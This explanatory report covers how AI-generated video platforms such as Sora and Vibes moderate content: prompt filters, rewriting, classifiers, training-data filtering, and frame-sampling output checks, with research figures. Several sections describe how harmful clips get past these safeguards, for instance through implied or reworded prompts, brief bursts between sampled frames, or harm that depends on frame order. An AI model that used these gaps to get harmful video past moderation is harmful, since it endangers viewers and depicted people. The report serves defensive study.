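# Content safety on platforms that generate all their own video: blocking before release, later review and user reports

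## What does a platform gain by generating every video itself?

A few social video platforms show only clips that an AI model has generated. Users describe a scene, and the company's software produces a short video with sound, which can go into a feed that other people scroll through. The best documented example is Sora, an app that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran from September 2025 to April 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a similar feed called Vibes.

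These platforms face the usual problems of social media, such as sexual material, violence, harassment and fakes of real people. But the company also runs the software that makes the videos, so it can use generation-time blocking, which means refusing a request or withholding the resulting clip before any viewer sees it. Automated scans, human reviewers and user reports are older safeguards that deal with clips users have already posted. Much of the practical argument about safety on these platforms is about how to divide the work between blocking and later review.

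### Generators, classifiers and their errors

A video generator is a model that has learned from a large body of existing video how to produce new frames that fit a description. Recent systems also produce matching speech and sound. The description, called the prompt, is usually a sentence or two of text, sometimes with a photo or a short video attached. A classifier is a separate kind of model that scores an item, such as a prompt or a set of frames, on how likely it is to break a given rule. The system blocks any item that scores above a threshold the company sets.

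Suppose users send 10,000 requests in an hour and 100 of them break a rule. The classifier blocks 270 requests, of which 90 break a rule and 180 do not. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking requests that it catches, is 90%, and the other ten get through. The 180 permitted requests that it blocks are called false blocks. They make up only 1.8% of the 9,900 permitted requests, but two-thirds of all blocked requests. Results like this are common when violations are rare.

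Lowering the threshold might raise recall to 97% but also increase false blocks to 600. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the company needs a better classifier or better information about what the user wanted. A platform that generates its own video has an advantage in getting that information.

### One clip, from prompt to removal

A Sora user might want a video of a friend riding a skateboard off a garage roof. The friend has already recorded a cameo, a feature that OpenAI later renamed "character" and that puts a consenting person's face and voice into generated clips. The user types the request and adds the friend's cameo. A prompt filter checks the text and any uploaded picture or video before the model generates anything, so a blocked request never produces a video.

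If the request passes, the generator makes the clip and an output check examines it, because an innocent description can still produce a bad video. On Sora, this check covered several frames of each clip and a transcript of the speech, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published on the app's launch day.

A clip that passes both checks becomes a private draft. On Sora, the friend could also see the draft, because the app showed people all videos that used their cameo, including other users' drafts, and let them delete or report them. A video went to the feed only after the user chose to post it.

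After a clip is posted, an automated check called the feed scan decides whether it may stay up or be recommended. The skateboard clip could be acceptable to make and still unsuitable to show to strangers, because OpenAI's list of material that it might keep out of the feed included dangerous challenges that minors were likely to imitate. If the scan lets the clip through, a viewer may report it, or a human reviewer may find it during proactive monitoring, the platform's own search for violations that nobody has reported. Either route can lead to removal.

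Exposure is the amount of harmful material people watch before the platform removes it. Blocking a video before release prevents any exposure if it works, whereas later review and user reports can only limit exposure.

### What a host of uploads does not know

A company that hosts uploads enters this sequence about halfway, when it receives a finished file. It can still scan the file before publishing it, so checking in advance is not unique to platforms like Sora. But it does not know what the uploader asked for, which tool made the clip, whether the clip started from a photograph of a real person, or how many earlier attempts the tool refused. It has to judge the clip from the picture, the sound, the caption and whatever it knows about the account.

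A platform that generates a video has the user's prompt, which a platform that only hosts uploads never receives. The prompt matters most when the clip looks ordinary. A video of a man confessing to a crime might be a scene from a short film or a fake of the user's neighbour, and the frames may be identical in both cases. If the prompt names the neighbour, the platform can tell that the video is a fake of him. Prompts don't always reveal this, since users can describe what they want indirectly.

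Operating the generator also gives the company control over its output. It can withdraw a feature that causes trouble, and it can attach provenance data (watermarks or signed metadata showing that a file was generated and by which tool) to each clip as the system makes it. OpenAI attached such data to Sora videos and kept internal search tools that matched images and audio, so that its staff could trace a video back to the app. The drawback is that when a bad clip gets out, the company cannot say that somebody else made it.

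### How OpenAI divided the work

OpenAI wrote in *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) that its "first layer of defense is at the point of creation". It explained that because every post came from Sora, it could build guardrails into the generation process. The company wanted proactive guardrails "where the risks are highest" and, for the rest, "report + takedown", which means removing a clip after a user or an affected person complains. It argued that too many restrictions stifle creativity and too much freedom undermines trust. OpenAI added that the same approach had worked well for image generation in ChatGPT, but it gave no figures.

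Deciding which risks count as highest is difficult, and the document offers little guidance. It lists fourteen kinds of content that OpenAI might remove from the feed and from other places where users share clips, ranging from graphic sexual content and extremist propaganda to bullying, remarks about people's appearance and low-quality engagement bait. It does not separate those to block at creation from those to leave for later. OpenAI's launch statement names sexual material, terrorist propaganda and the promotion of self-harm as things the creation checks tried to stop. Bullying is not among those examples. The omission may be accidental, but bullying depends heavily on who is in the clip and who is watching, and a single prompt provides little evidence of either.

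The document also distinguishes removing a clip from limiting its spread, so OpenAI could allow a borderline clip without showing it to everyone. OpenAI could delete content that broke its general usage policies. Under additional distribution guidelines, it could keep a clip out of the feed and user galleries, and it filtered material unsuitable for younger users out of teenagers' accounts. Its recommendation system could also consider whether a post was "violative or appropriate".

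Human reviewers followed up user reports and checked feed activity for what the automated scan had missed. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), they concentrated on "the highest-impact harms". If that is accurate, early blocking and most human review focused on the serious categories, while the milder ones depended on the feed scan and user reports.

### Why Sora closed

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025 and ended access through the app and the web on 26 April 2026, less than seven months later. It had announced the closure on 24 March, the day after issuing its last safety statement for the app. Outside developers could use the model for longer through its programming interface, which was due to close on 24 September, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

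In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson attributed the closure to a need for focus and growing demand for computing power, and said the research team would continue simulating the physical world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) likewise attributed the decision to a shortage of processing power and a shift towards products for businesses. Engadget also cited an estimate that new downloads of the app fell 32% from November to December 2025, a time of year when most apps do well.

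The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the app cost about a million dollars a day and that its users fell from roughly one million to 500,000. The Journal also reported copyright problems and said some people inside OpenAI worried that low-quality engagement videos would damage the brand. Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*, took the same reporting to mean that OpenAI shut the app down mainly to free computing power for coding and business products, and less because of its running costs or the legal risk.

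The app drew complaints about deepfakes, realistic fakes of real people. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union, but it presents this as background, not as the cause of the closure. Copyright and brand worries do involve content, so the closure can't be called unrelated to what people made with the app. None of these accounts says that moderation failed or had become too expensive, and the closure is poor evidence either way about how well the safeguards worked.

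### Vibes, and whose model it runs on

Meta opened Vibes, a feed inside its Meta AI app, in the same month as Sora. *Introducing Vibes* (Meta, 2025) describes how users could start from scratch, rework material they already had, or remix a video from the feed. Meta extended the feed to Europe that November (*Bringing Vibes to Europe*, 2025) and began testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico early in 2026. In the statement that Social Media Today printed, Meta reported "strong early traction" but gave no number of users.

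Vibes has outlasted Sora. Meta's help pages still explain how to make and post clips on it, though people can't do so in every country. The separate app's audience looks modest. AppGoblin's *Vibes* puts the Android version at about 1.4 million installs and 136,000 monthly users. These outside estimates exclude iPhone users and anyone who watches inside Meta AI.

It is less clear whether Meta makes the videos with its own model. Website Planet reported at launch that Meta was relying on two outside companies, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, while it developed models in-house. On 7 July 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* presented the company's own image and video models. The image model was ready for users, but Meta was still building the video model and expected it in the coming months, according to The Next Web's *Meta debuts Muse Image*. Meta's product page, *Bring your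 ideas to life with Vibes*, credits only "industry-leading media creation models", which could be Meta's or another company's.

A company that uses a partner's generator can still filter prompts and check the output for safety, because both steps happen on its own servers, but it probably has less control over what the generator has learned to produce.

### Four openings in a closed system

Even when every clip comes out of the company's own software, material and people from outside still get in, and clips get out.

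Uploads are the clearest case. By March 2026, Sora let users turn photographs of family and friends into video if they attested that the people pictured had consented. OpenAI had no easy way to check this, so it applied stricter guardrails to these videos than to cameos, and stricter ones still when a photograph showed a child or someone who looked young. On Vibes, Meta lets people upload their own video, trim it to ten seconds and have the software remake it in a new style. The resulting clip is AI-generated, but the people and events in it may be real.

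Real people's likenesses remain a problem even when users can't upload video, because the frames don't show whether the person consented. The same ten-second clip can be a joke between friends or abuse, depending on whether the person agreed, so a record of permissions helps more here than a classifier can. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* lists four settings for who may use a person's likeness, from "only me" to everyone on the apps, and says the person can delete any resulting clip or draft. Someone who deletes their likeness from Vibes must still delete existing clips separately. OpenAI tried to block public figures unless they had set up a cameo, while Meta allows images of "certain public figures".

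A company can also open this gap through its choice of default settings. In July 2026, Meta released its Muse image model with a feature that let users generate pictures of people from their public Instagram accounts, unless those people had opted out. *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta withdrew the feature within three days. The objectors included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the talent agency CAA, and *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026) quotes Meta's admission that it had "missed the mark". The feature made still images and was not part of Vibes, but it is relevant here because it drew these objections while working as Meta had designed it, without any filter failing.

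People write comments and direct messages themselves, so these never pass through the generator. Comments under a harmless skateboard clip can still be bullying. For comments and messages, Sora used the same tools as an ordinary social network. Users could block one another, and adults could not start conversations with teenagers. The launch statement said that users could report videos, profiles and comments, and the March 2026 version added direct messages and characters.

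Clips can leave the platform that generated them. Meta lets users save a remix to their device or share it to their other profiles once they have posted it. Users can also share Vibes clips directly to Instagram and Facebook, where they appear among videos that people filmed. A saved file may keep its watermark or metadata, but the Vibes feed scan and report button don't cover a copy on someone's phone.

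## What can be stopped before a video is made?

A platform can first act to prevent harmful clips when it chooses the material its model will learn from. It can then train the model to avoid particular content and, once the app is open, check each request. Checking a request takes very little time. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured a prompt filter that took about 0.04 seconds per request, compared with nearly nine seconds to generate the five-second clip.

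### Filtering the training data

OpenAI removed the most explicit and violent material, along with some hate symbols, from the data it used to train the first Sora model, according to its *Sora System Card* (2024), which describes the model's risks and safeguards. The idea is that a model should be bad at producing material it wasn't trained on.

A model that has learned what children look like and what adult sexual material looks like may combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse images. Thorn and All Tech Is Human, two organisations that work on child safety, therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

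Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing pictures of children from training data prevents image models from generating such material. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the forbidden combination. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in a dataset. The best found 94%, which would leave millions of pictures of children in the billion-image datasets that developers commonly use. They then trained models from scratch on filtered data and asked people to judge the results. Filtering made the combination harder to produce, and the children in the pictures looked at least six years older. Even so, at most 12 prompts were enough to produce the combination with high probability.

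A large drop in the success rate can still give weak protection because a user can keep trying. If one request succeeds with probability r, at least one of n independent requests succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If filtering cut r from 90% to 25%, the chance of at least one success in eleven attempts would still be about 96%.

Filtering also worsened the results of harmless requests. The filtered models were worse at producing playgrounds, and at producing young women when the prompt was "woman" or "mother". Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers had removed all pictures of people from its training data. It produced no people, so it would be useless for a social video app.

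Researchers have concluded that filtering training data gives no protection once outsiders can download a model, because they can retrain it on whatever the developer removed. Filtering gives limited protection when the company keeps the model on its own servers, as OpenAI did with Sora.

### Training the model away from an action

A company can also alter a finished model so that it no longer produces a particular thing. This technique, called concept erasure, works well for objects. In tests reported in *CleanVideo* (2026), the rate at which a recognition model identified the erased object fell from 83.8% to 1.4%, while the rate for other content fell only from 73.7% to 71.6%.

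Many of a video platform's rules concern actions, though, which are harder to erase from a model. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, adapted a widely used image-erasure method to an open video model and tried to remove six actions: kicking, pushing, biting, punching, slapping and headbutting. Only three of the six became weaker in the model's videos, and punching and slapping scored higher than before. A company that looked only at the training figures would have missed this, because the error that the method tries to minimise fell by about 97%.

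Liu and Zhang's tentative explanation has to do with how these generators follow a prompt. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

If s is 5, any trace of kicking left in the difference is multiplied by five at every step. The paper's method subtracts the action's contribution before this multiplication. On average, it weakened the six actions about four times as much as the standard method did, although punching hardly changed. In another test, suppressing the part of the model that tracks time stopped almost all movement in the video, including the camera's.

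Even perfect erasure would remove too much for a general video app, because a model that can't show a kick can't show a football match. Most rules about actions depend on the scene, so the platform has to apply them to individual requests.

### Blocklists, rewriting and classifiers

The simplest prompt filter is a blocklist, a list of words and phrases that the platform refuses. OpenAI built Sora's blocklists from its experience with earlier image generators and from the requests of testers and early users. A blocklist is fast, but it ignores context. "Shoot" can mean firing a gun or filming with a camera, and a user can describe a shooting without using the word.

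OpenAI's first Sora model also used a language model to rewrite prompts, mainly to give people better videos but partly for safety. The rewriting removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and steered requests away from the styles of living artists. Someone who asked for a celebrity might therefore get a video of a stranger instead of a refusal.

Classifiers can take more of the request into account. OpenAI ran one over text, images and video, and added a customised version of its GPT language model for harder subjects such as deceptive content. These slower checks could run during the several seconds it takes to generate a video, without making the user wait longer.

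In OpenAI's test of about 200 requests for nudity or suggestive content, input checks stopped 97.25%. Adding output checks raised the total to 97.59%, a difference of about one request. A separate filter for deceptive election content caught 98.23% of the violating prompts in a set of roughly 500 synthetic prompts. Of the prompts it flagged, 88.80% broke the rule and the rest were permitted. OpenAI designed these tests itself. During development, outside testers found ways past the filters, and OpenAI used their results to adjust the blocklists and thresholds.

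*TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared basic versions of all three approaches on the same 700 unsafe requests across 14 categories. The table shows how often these requests led to a video that an automatic judge rated harmful.

| Added safeguard | PixVerse 5.5 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 70.3% | 90.7% |
| Keyword blocklist | 62.3% | 58.7% | 82.4% |
| Text classifier | 45.9% | 34.6% | 68.3% |
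| Rewriting by a language model | 31.3% | 42.2% | 51.6% |

The blocklist helped least on all three models. Rewriting did better than the classifier on PixVerse and Sora 2 but worse on Veo. The comparison is a little unfair to classifiers, because the one tested was a small model built to detect toxic comments. The categories include copyright and political sensitivity, where platforms' rules differ, so the gaps between the rows are more informative than the absolute percentages.

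### Checking what users upload

A platform can avoid the risks of uploads by refusing them. When Sora 2 launched, OpenAI accepted no video uploads and no images that showed a photorealistic person, according to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). By March 2026 it had relaxed the rule on images.

A platform that accepts uploads can compare them with databases of known child sexual abuse images. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from each file and looks for the same or a very similar code in the database. OpenAI used a matching service from Thorn, rejected confirmed matches and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives such reports. In a description of its child-safety work, OpenAI says it also reports and bans users who ask for abuse material without uploading any. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*,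 a guide for outside developers, lists other matching services, including one for video, and notes that NCMEC keeps a separate list of AI-generated abuse material.

A match with an image in the database is strong evidence, because someone has already examined that image. But the software can't match newly made images, which aren't in the database, or written prompts. OpenAI therefore also ran a Thorn classifier that looks for uncatalogued abuse images. Neither tool can stop someone from uploading an innocent family photograph to misuse it. To prevent that, the platform needs to detect whether a picture shows a child.

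### How well the first Sora recognised children

OpenAI built a classifier that used an image and any accompanying text to predict whether the person shown was under 18, and published a test of it in December 2024. If the classifier flagged a photograph, Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would not turn it into a video. If it flagged a written request, Sora could still make the clip but applied much stricter limits on sexual content, violence and self-harm.

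The rules allowed drawings and cartoons of children as long as they were not sexual, so the classifier was supposed to flag only realistic children. OpenAI tested it on 4,974 images. (The card seems to have swapped the percentages for the two adult groups, so the figures here come from its counts.)

| What the image showed | Images | Flagged as under 18 | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% |
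| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 97.37% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 99.27% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% |

Recall was 97.86%, so the classifier missed 34 of the 1,589 images of realistic children, or about one in 47. The system treated those images as if they showed adults. Other checks for sexual content involving minors still applied, but the system did not refuse the images outright.

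Of the 1,921 flagged images, 366 did not show a realistic child, so precision was 80.95%. Of those 366, 323 were drawings or other fictitious pictures of children. Someone who wanted to animate a character from their own picture book had nearly a one in three chance of a refusal, although the rules allowed the video.

Adults had much less trouble, with 36 false flags among 1,370 realistic pictures. But these mistakes probably aren't spread evenly. An adult who looks young may have several photographs refused, while most people never have one refused. OpenAI acknowledged that age-prediction models may systematically underestimate the age of people from some racial groups, but it didn't publish its own results by race.

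Nearly a third of the test images showed realistic children, and precision falls when such images are rarer. If users uploaded 10,000 photographs and 500 showed children, the classifier would, at the same error rates, catch about 489 of those 500, miss 11, and wrongly flag about 250 photographs of adults. About a third of the refusals would be mistakes, even with no cartoons among the uploads.

These results are two years old, and OpenAI later changed what happens after a flag. For Sora 2, when OpenAI's classifiers detected a possible minor in an upload or cameo, the company applied tighter limits to any video that started from it. It also used stricter thresholds for users it believed to be under 18, regardless of who appeared in the video.

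### Reading the picture and the text together

When a request includes an upload, the upload and the text may each look harmless alone. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pictures of two presidential candidates with an instruction to make them hug, which together produce a fake video of a political event. The image can also be ambiguous. A photograph of hands beside a knife could be the first frame of a cooking video or a self-harm video, and only the text shows which one is being requested.

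Ma and colleagues assembled 392 pairs of an opening image and a text prompt in ten categories, including violence, privacy and animal cruelty. They ran a text-only safety classifier on the prompts and an image-only classifier on the images. In seven of the ten categories, the classifiers failed about 80% of the time. The classifiers did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the text more often made the purpose clear. Even so, the text classifier caught only about 35% of the self-harm prompts, and it caught none of the misinformation prompts.

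Some of the failures are ordinary classifier errors, because some prompts in the set name the harm. Ma and colleagues did not test a classifier that reads both parts together, so it is unclear how much of the large gap they found such a classifier would close.

Whatever the exact numbers, there is a good reason to read the image and the text together. A platform that checks them separately can stop the fake hug only by refusing every picture of a candidate or every request for a hug. If it reads them together, it can refuse just the combination. OpenAI was already doing this in 2024, when its customised GPT filter received the uploaded media and the text in the same call. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), its current image generator also analyses the input image and the prompt together to look for malicious edits.

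### Requests that do not name the harm

Some text prompts cause the same difficulty without any upload. Cao and colleagues mainly study video that people watch while the model is still generating it, but they also tested prompt filtering. They used a language model as the filter, asking it whether to refuse each request. They generated a video for every request, including the ones the filter blocked, to see what each block would have prevented.

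The filter blocked 366 of 374 prompts that named a harm and none of 225 ordinary ones. The eight harmful prompts it let through produced no video that the automatic judge flagged. Cao and colleagues then wrote 509 requests that never named any harm, and the filter blocked 21.8% of them.

| Type of request | Requests | Blocked by the filter | Produced harmful video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm implied | 150 | 37.3% | 30.7% |
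| Harmless details that are unsafe together | 132 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Scene that changes partway through | 97 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Plainly benign, in a risky domain | 130 | 20.8% | 23.8% |
| Ordinary requests, for comparison | 225 | 0.0% | 2.7% |

The 21.8% is not a recall figure, because the 509 requests include 130 that were plainly benign, and almost four-fifths of the 509 produced no harmful video. A bigger concern for a platform is that the blocks did not match the harm very closely. The filter blocked scenes that change partway through twice as often as combinations of harmless details, although the changing scenes were only about half as likely to produce a harmful video. How a request began also affected whether it was blocked. The filter blocked 24.0% of one group of requests that implied harm, but 64.0% of the same requests when they opened with an innocent scene. Some prompts that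 it had blocked for naming the harm also got through after rewording.

The 130 benign requests were for scenes such as an amateur boxing match, a slaughterhouse line for a report on the food industry, or a life-drawing class. The filter blocked 27 of them, and 31 produced harmful video. Even if all 27 blocked requests were among those 31, four harmful videos would still have got through.

A better prompt filter would not solve this, because a generator starts each clip from random noise, and the same words can produce a clean boxing match one time and a bloody one the next. A filter whose only input is the prompt could be trained to recognize that slaughterhouse requests often produce harmful videos, but it could not predict which ones would. The platform would have to either accept that about a quarter of these requests produce harmful videos or refuse them all and lose roughly three acceptable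 videos for every harmful one it prevents.

The automatic judge also makes mistakes. It flagged 2.7% of the footage from 225 ordinary requests, and Cao and colleagues treat this as its false-alarm rate because none of those requests asked for anything risky. The judge flagged footage from benign requests in risky domains almost nine times as often, so a 2.7% false-alarm rate would explain only a small part of those flags.

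The judge may well make more mistakes on boxing than on everyday scenes, though. Cao and colleagues had 50 people check a sample of its decisions on short video segments. The judge was right about 96.1% of the segments it flagged if arguable ones count as harmful, but only 81.4% if they count as safe. Some of the 31 harmful videos may therefore be borderline cases that a platform would allow. The generator was also a small open model that its developers released without a filter, and a commercial model might produce harmful videos less often.

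A suspicious prompt can also produce a safe picture. OpenAI tested its current image generator with prompts it had designed to produce rule-breaking pictures. Of these attempts, 77.0% produced a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe picture that got through. A filter that refused every suspicious prompt would have stopped many acceptable images. Sexual prompts were the exception, since only 10.4% of them led to a safe picture. The wording of a request is a much better guide to the result in that category, so early blocking stops fewer acceptable images.

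### Predicting where a scene is heading

Rewriting a prompt can make a bad result less likely without anyone knowing which clip would have gone wrong, while a filter can only accept or refuse the prompt. Zou and colleagues' defence, TrajShield, uses rewriting to deal with scenes that become harmful as they continue. Their example is a prompt for two men having a heated argument in a parking lot. The prompt contains nothing to block, but a generator that continues the scene plausibly may end it with a fight.

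TrajShield uses a language model to predict what a clip will show before the generator starts. It separates the setting and the user's purpose from the action, then divides the action into a beginning, a middle and an end, filling in whatever the user left out. Each stage gets three risk scores, for harmful content in the stage itself, escalation since the previous stage, and where the scene will end up if it continues. The highest of the three counts as the risk for that stage, so a low score for content can't offset a high score for escalation.

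If every stage stays below a set risk threshold, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise, TrajShield rewrites the action from the earliest risky stage onward, keeping the people, the place and the visual style. The two men might end up in a tense standoff with no physical contact.

With TrajShield, the share of unsafe requests that produced harmful video fell from about 70% to 18% on average across six video models. On Sora 2 it fell from 90.7% to 20.9%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary rewriting of requests. Human judges put the Sora 2 figure with TrajShield at 19.4%.

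The prediction step accounts for much of the improvement. When Zou and colleagues removed it in a test on another video model, Kling 2.1, the rate of harmful results in the gore category rose from 20% to 60%. The gore rate on Kling also ranged from 16% to 42% depending on which of five language models they used.

Zou and colleagues did not measure how often TrajShield changes prompts that need no change. They did check video quality on 300 harmless prompts. On Sora 2, a score for how well the video matched the prompt was 0.716 with TrajShield and 0.715 without it. On Veo 3.1, the score fell slightly, from 0.717 to 0.701. But those prompts described everyday activities, so there was little reason to change them. The filter that Cao and colleagues tested also seemed to make no mistakes on ordinary requests, yet it blocked a fifth of the benign ones about boxing, slaughterhouses and life drawing.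 TrajShield still needs testing on prompts like those, or on scenes from crime dramas.

An unnecessary rewrite is also harder to notice than a refusal. Someone whose fight scene has turned into an argument may think the model is bad at fights. By contrast, Sora 2 users were complaining about refusals within about a week of the app's launch, as 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported. With TrajShield in place, nearly one in five of the unsafe requests still produced a harmful video, which the platform could catch only by checking the video itself.

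## What can be caught by checking the finished video?

An output check examines the generated video, so it can block a bloody boxing match and release a clean one, even if both came from the same prompt. But the check runs only after the platform has paid to generate the video and the user has waited for a clip that may never arrive. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, when developers using the Veo generator get back fewer videos than they requested, the safety filters have blocked some of the results.

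### From frames to a verdict

A video is a series of still pictures, often 24 or 30 for every second. The simplest output check samples some of these frames and runs an image classifier on each. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), a paper on a real-time video editor, suggests taking frames from the beginning, middle and end of the clip. The classifier gives each frame a score, and the system compares the highest score with a threshold:

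block if max(score of frame 1, score of frame 2, …, score of frame N) > threshold

If the highest score passes the threshold, the platform blocks the whole clip or sends it to a human reviewer.

Averaging the scores would hide brief violations. If one frame out of 20 scores 0.95 and the others score 0.02, the average is only about 0.07. But if the classifier uses the highest score, every extra frame adds a chance of a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent. It would block 2% of harmless clips if it checked 20 frames per clip, and 26% if it checked 300. The real increase would be smaller, because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to get the same score. Still, a company that checks more frames may have to raise its threshold to avoid extra false blocks.

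The system can also read any writing in the picture, such as a slur on a T-shirt or somebody's home address. Speech recognition software turns the soundtrack into a transcript, which goes to a text classifier. For Sora 2, OpenAI also ran its safety models on a written description of each scene. A description can record who is doing what to whom, which a single frame may not show, but only if the model writing the description detects it.

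### What falls between the samples

OpenAI scanned two frames per second of each finished video from its first Sora model for child-safety violations, and one per second for deceptive election content. A 20-second clip, the longest Sora then allowed, has 600 frames at 30 frames a second, and the child-safety check would scan 40 of them.

Suppose a clip like this contains six harmful frames in a row, lasting a fifth of a second, and the check samples every fifteenth frame, or two frames a second. The burst can start at any of 15 positions relative to the sampled frames, and six of these positions put a sampled frame inside it. If all positions are equally likely, the chance of sampling the burst is 6/15, or 40%. At one frame a second, it is 6/30, or 20%. Any burst of at least half a second is certain to include a sampled frame at two frames a second.

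The classifier must still recognise the frame as harmful. If it does so 90% of the time, the overall chance of catching the six-frame burst is 36%. Viewers may barely notice something so short, but they can pause the clip or share a screenshot.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, tested a check that sampled eight frames from clips of about four seconds, roughly the rate OpenAI had used for child safety. They collected 107 clips that passed the check but that an AI judge considered harmful when it looked at the frames together. They then scored all 97 frames of each clip. In 35 clips, at least one frame would have triggered a block if the check had sampled it. Scoring every frame would have stopped these clips, but it would have taken about twelve times as many classifier runs. The other 72 clips would still have passed, because none of their frames triggered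 a block.

### Harm that depends on the order

A check that scores each frame separately and keeps the highest score is order-blind, meaning its verdict doesn't depend on the order of the frames. For example, if a video of a car backing away from a pedestrian is played in reverse, the car appears to drive at the pedestrian. The check will reach the same verdict on both versions because they contain the same frames.

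Cao, Guo and colleagues give a short proof of this. Shuffling a clip's frames reorders their scores without changing them, so the maximum score stays the same. The same reasoning applies to a check that turns each frame into a list of numbers, averages these lists and classifies the average, because an average doesn't depend on order either.

If a clip is harmful only because of the order of its frames, shuffling them makes it harmless. A check that ignores frame order must pass both versions or block both. Neither changing the threshold nor using a better image classifier can separate them, because both versions contain the same frames.

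To block the harmful version, a platform would have to set the check's threshold low enough to flag ordinary-looking frames, which would also block many ordinary clips with similar frames. Blocking the shuffled version wouldn't matter in itself, because nobody posts shuffled videos, but a user might reasonably want to make the reversed car video.

The proof covers only checks that ignore frame order completely. A check that samples frames at fixed positions doesn't quite do this, because shuffling changes which frames it samples. Many video models also receive information about each frame's position. Cao, Guo and colleagues therefore tested X-CLIP, a model that scores how well a video matches a text. On 168 real clips of people in motion, its average score was 0.2429 with the frames in order and 0.2430 with them shuffled, so in practice it made almost no use of the order.

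### How often such clips get past a frame check

Cao, Guo and colleagues tested whether generators produce this kind of clip, using 52 "sequential action" prompts from a published safety benchmark. Each prompt describes an action that becomes harmful as it unfolds, although its individual stages look innocent. The researchers used an open video model to make four clips from each unchanged prompt, then applied a keyword blocklist and a frame check.

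For 17 of the 52 prompts (32.7%), at least one of the four clips passed the checks even though the AI judge rated it harmful. This happened with 26 of the 208 clips (12.5%), and 20 of those 26 would have passed even if the check had scored every frame. Four other open video models produced similar results, with harmful clips getting through for 29% to 46% of the prompts tested.

The exact percentage depends on the threshold, which the researchers set using only 30 harmless clips. The share of prompts ranged from 27% to 62% across the thresholds that a different set of 30 might have given. The gap also seems to be specific to actions that unfold in stages. In another category, where the harm depends on a viewer connecting innocent elements, none of the 71 unchanged prompts produced a harmful clip that got through.

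The researchers tested their own reconstruction of a basic moderation system, built from public tools, not a commercial service. Sora 2 also had scene descriptions and a more capable model to review its output, so the 32.7% can't be read as its failure rate.

Since an AI judge had decided which clips were harmful, the researchers also asked 110 people to judge the material, in five groups of 22. Each group saw it in a different form, with harmless clips mixed in. Participants rated how strongly each item showed the harmful theme, from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted any rating above 50 as a block.

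| What the group saw | Blocked, clips the AI judge had called harmful | Blocked, harmless clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video in its original order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight still frames | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One still frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

People blocked reversed videos even less often than shuffled ones, although reversed movement is smooth. This rules out the simple explanation that people missed the harm in shuffled clips because the movement was too jerky to follow.

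The result for eight still frames is probably the most useful for a platform. The AI judge was given the same frames, and people who saw them together blocked nearly as many clips as people who watched the video. A check may therefore not need many more than eight frames, as long as it considers them together.

The 70.6% doesn't measure how often people would object to a typical clip, because the AI judge had already selected these clips as harmful. The questions also named the harmful theme, which might have encouraged people to see it, but the same question led to blocks on only about 5% of the harmless clips. When the researchers adjusted for cases where most people disagreed with the judge, the share of prompts that got a harmful clip through fell from 32.7% to 28.5%.

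When used as a detector that takes frame order into account, the AI judge had an AUC of 0.74, meaning it would score a random harmful clip higher than a random shuffled one about 74% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50, as would a check that looks at every frame separately. People's ratings scored 0.84.

The 0.74 result is partly circular, because the same model helped choose the clips by labeling them harmful in their original order. A platform also needs to separate harmful clips from ordinary ones, not from shuffled copies. The judge flagged none of the 64 harmless clips in the study, but these came from plainly harmless prompts, and the researchers did not set or test a limit on false blocks.

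### Video models don't always use the order

Many newer output checks could use a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures and text given together. These models can receive video frames in order, but they don't necessarily use the order.

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that shuffling a video's frames barely affected several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On one dataset, the score of the open model Qwen3-VL rose from 0.551 to 0.554. Specialised emotion-recognition models did much worse on shuffled clips, so the order of the frames contained useful information.

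*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) found no clear advantage for the true order over a shuffled one in 38 of 41 comparisons. One of its tests had only 105 questions, so it could have missed a small advantage.

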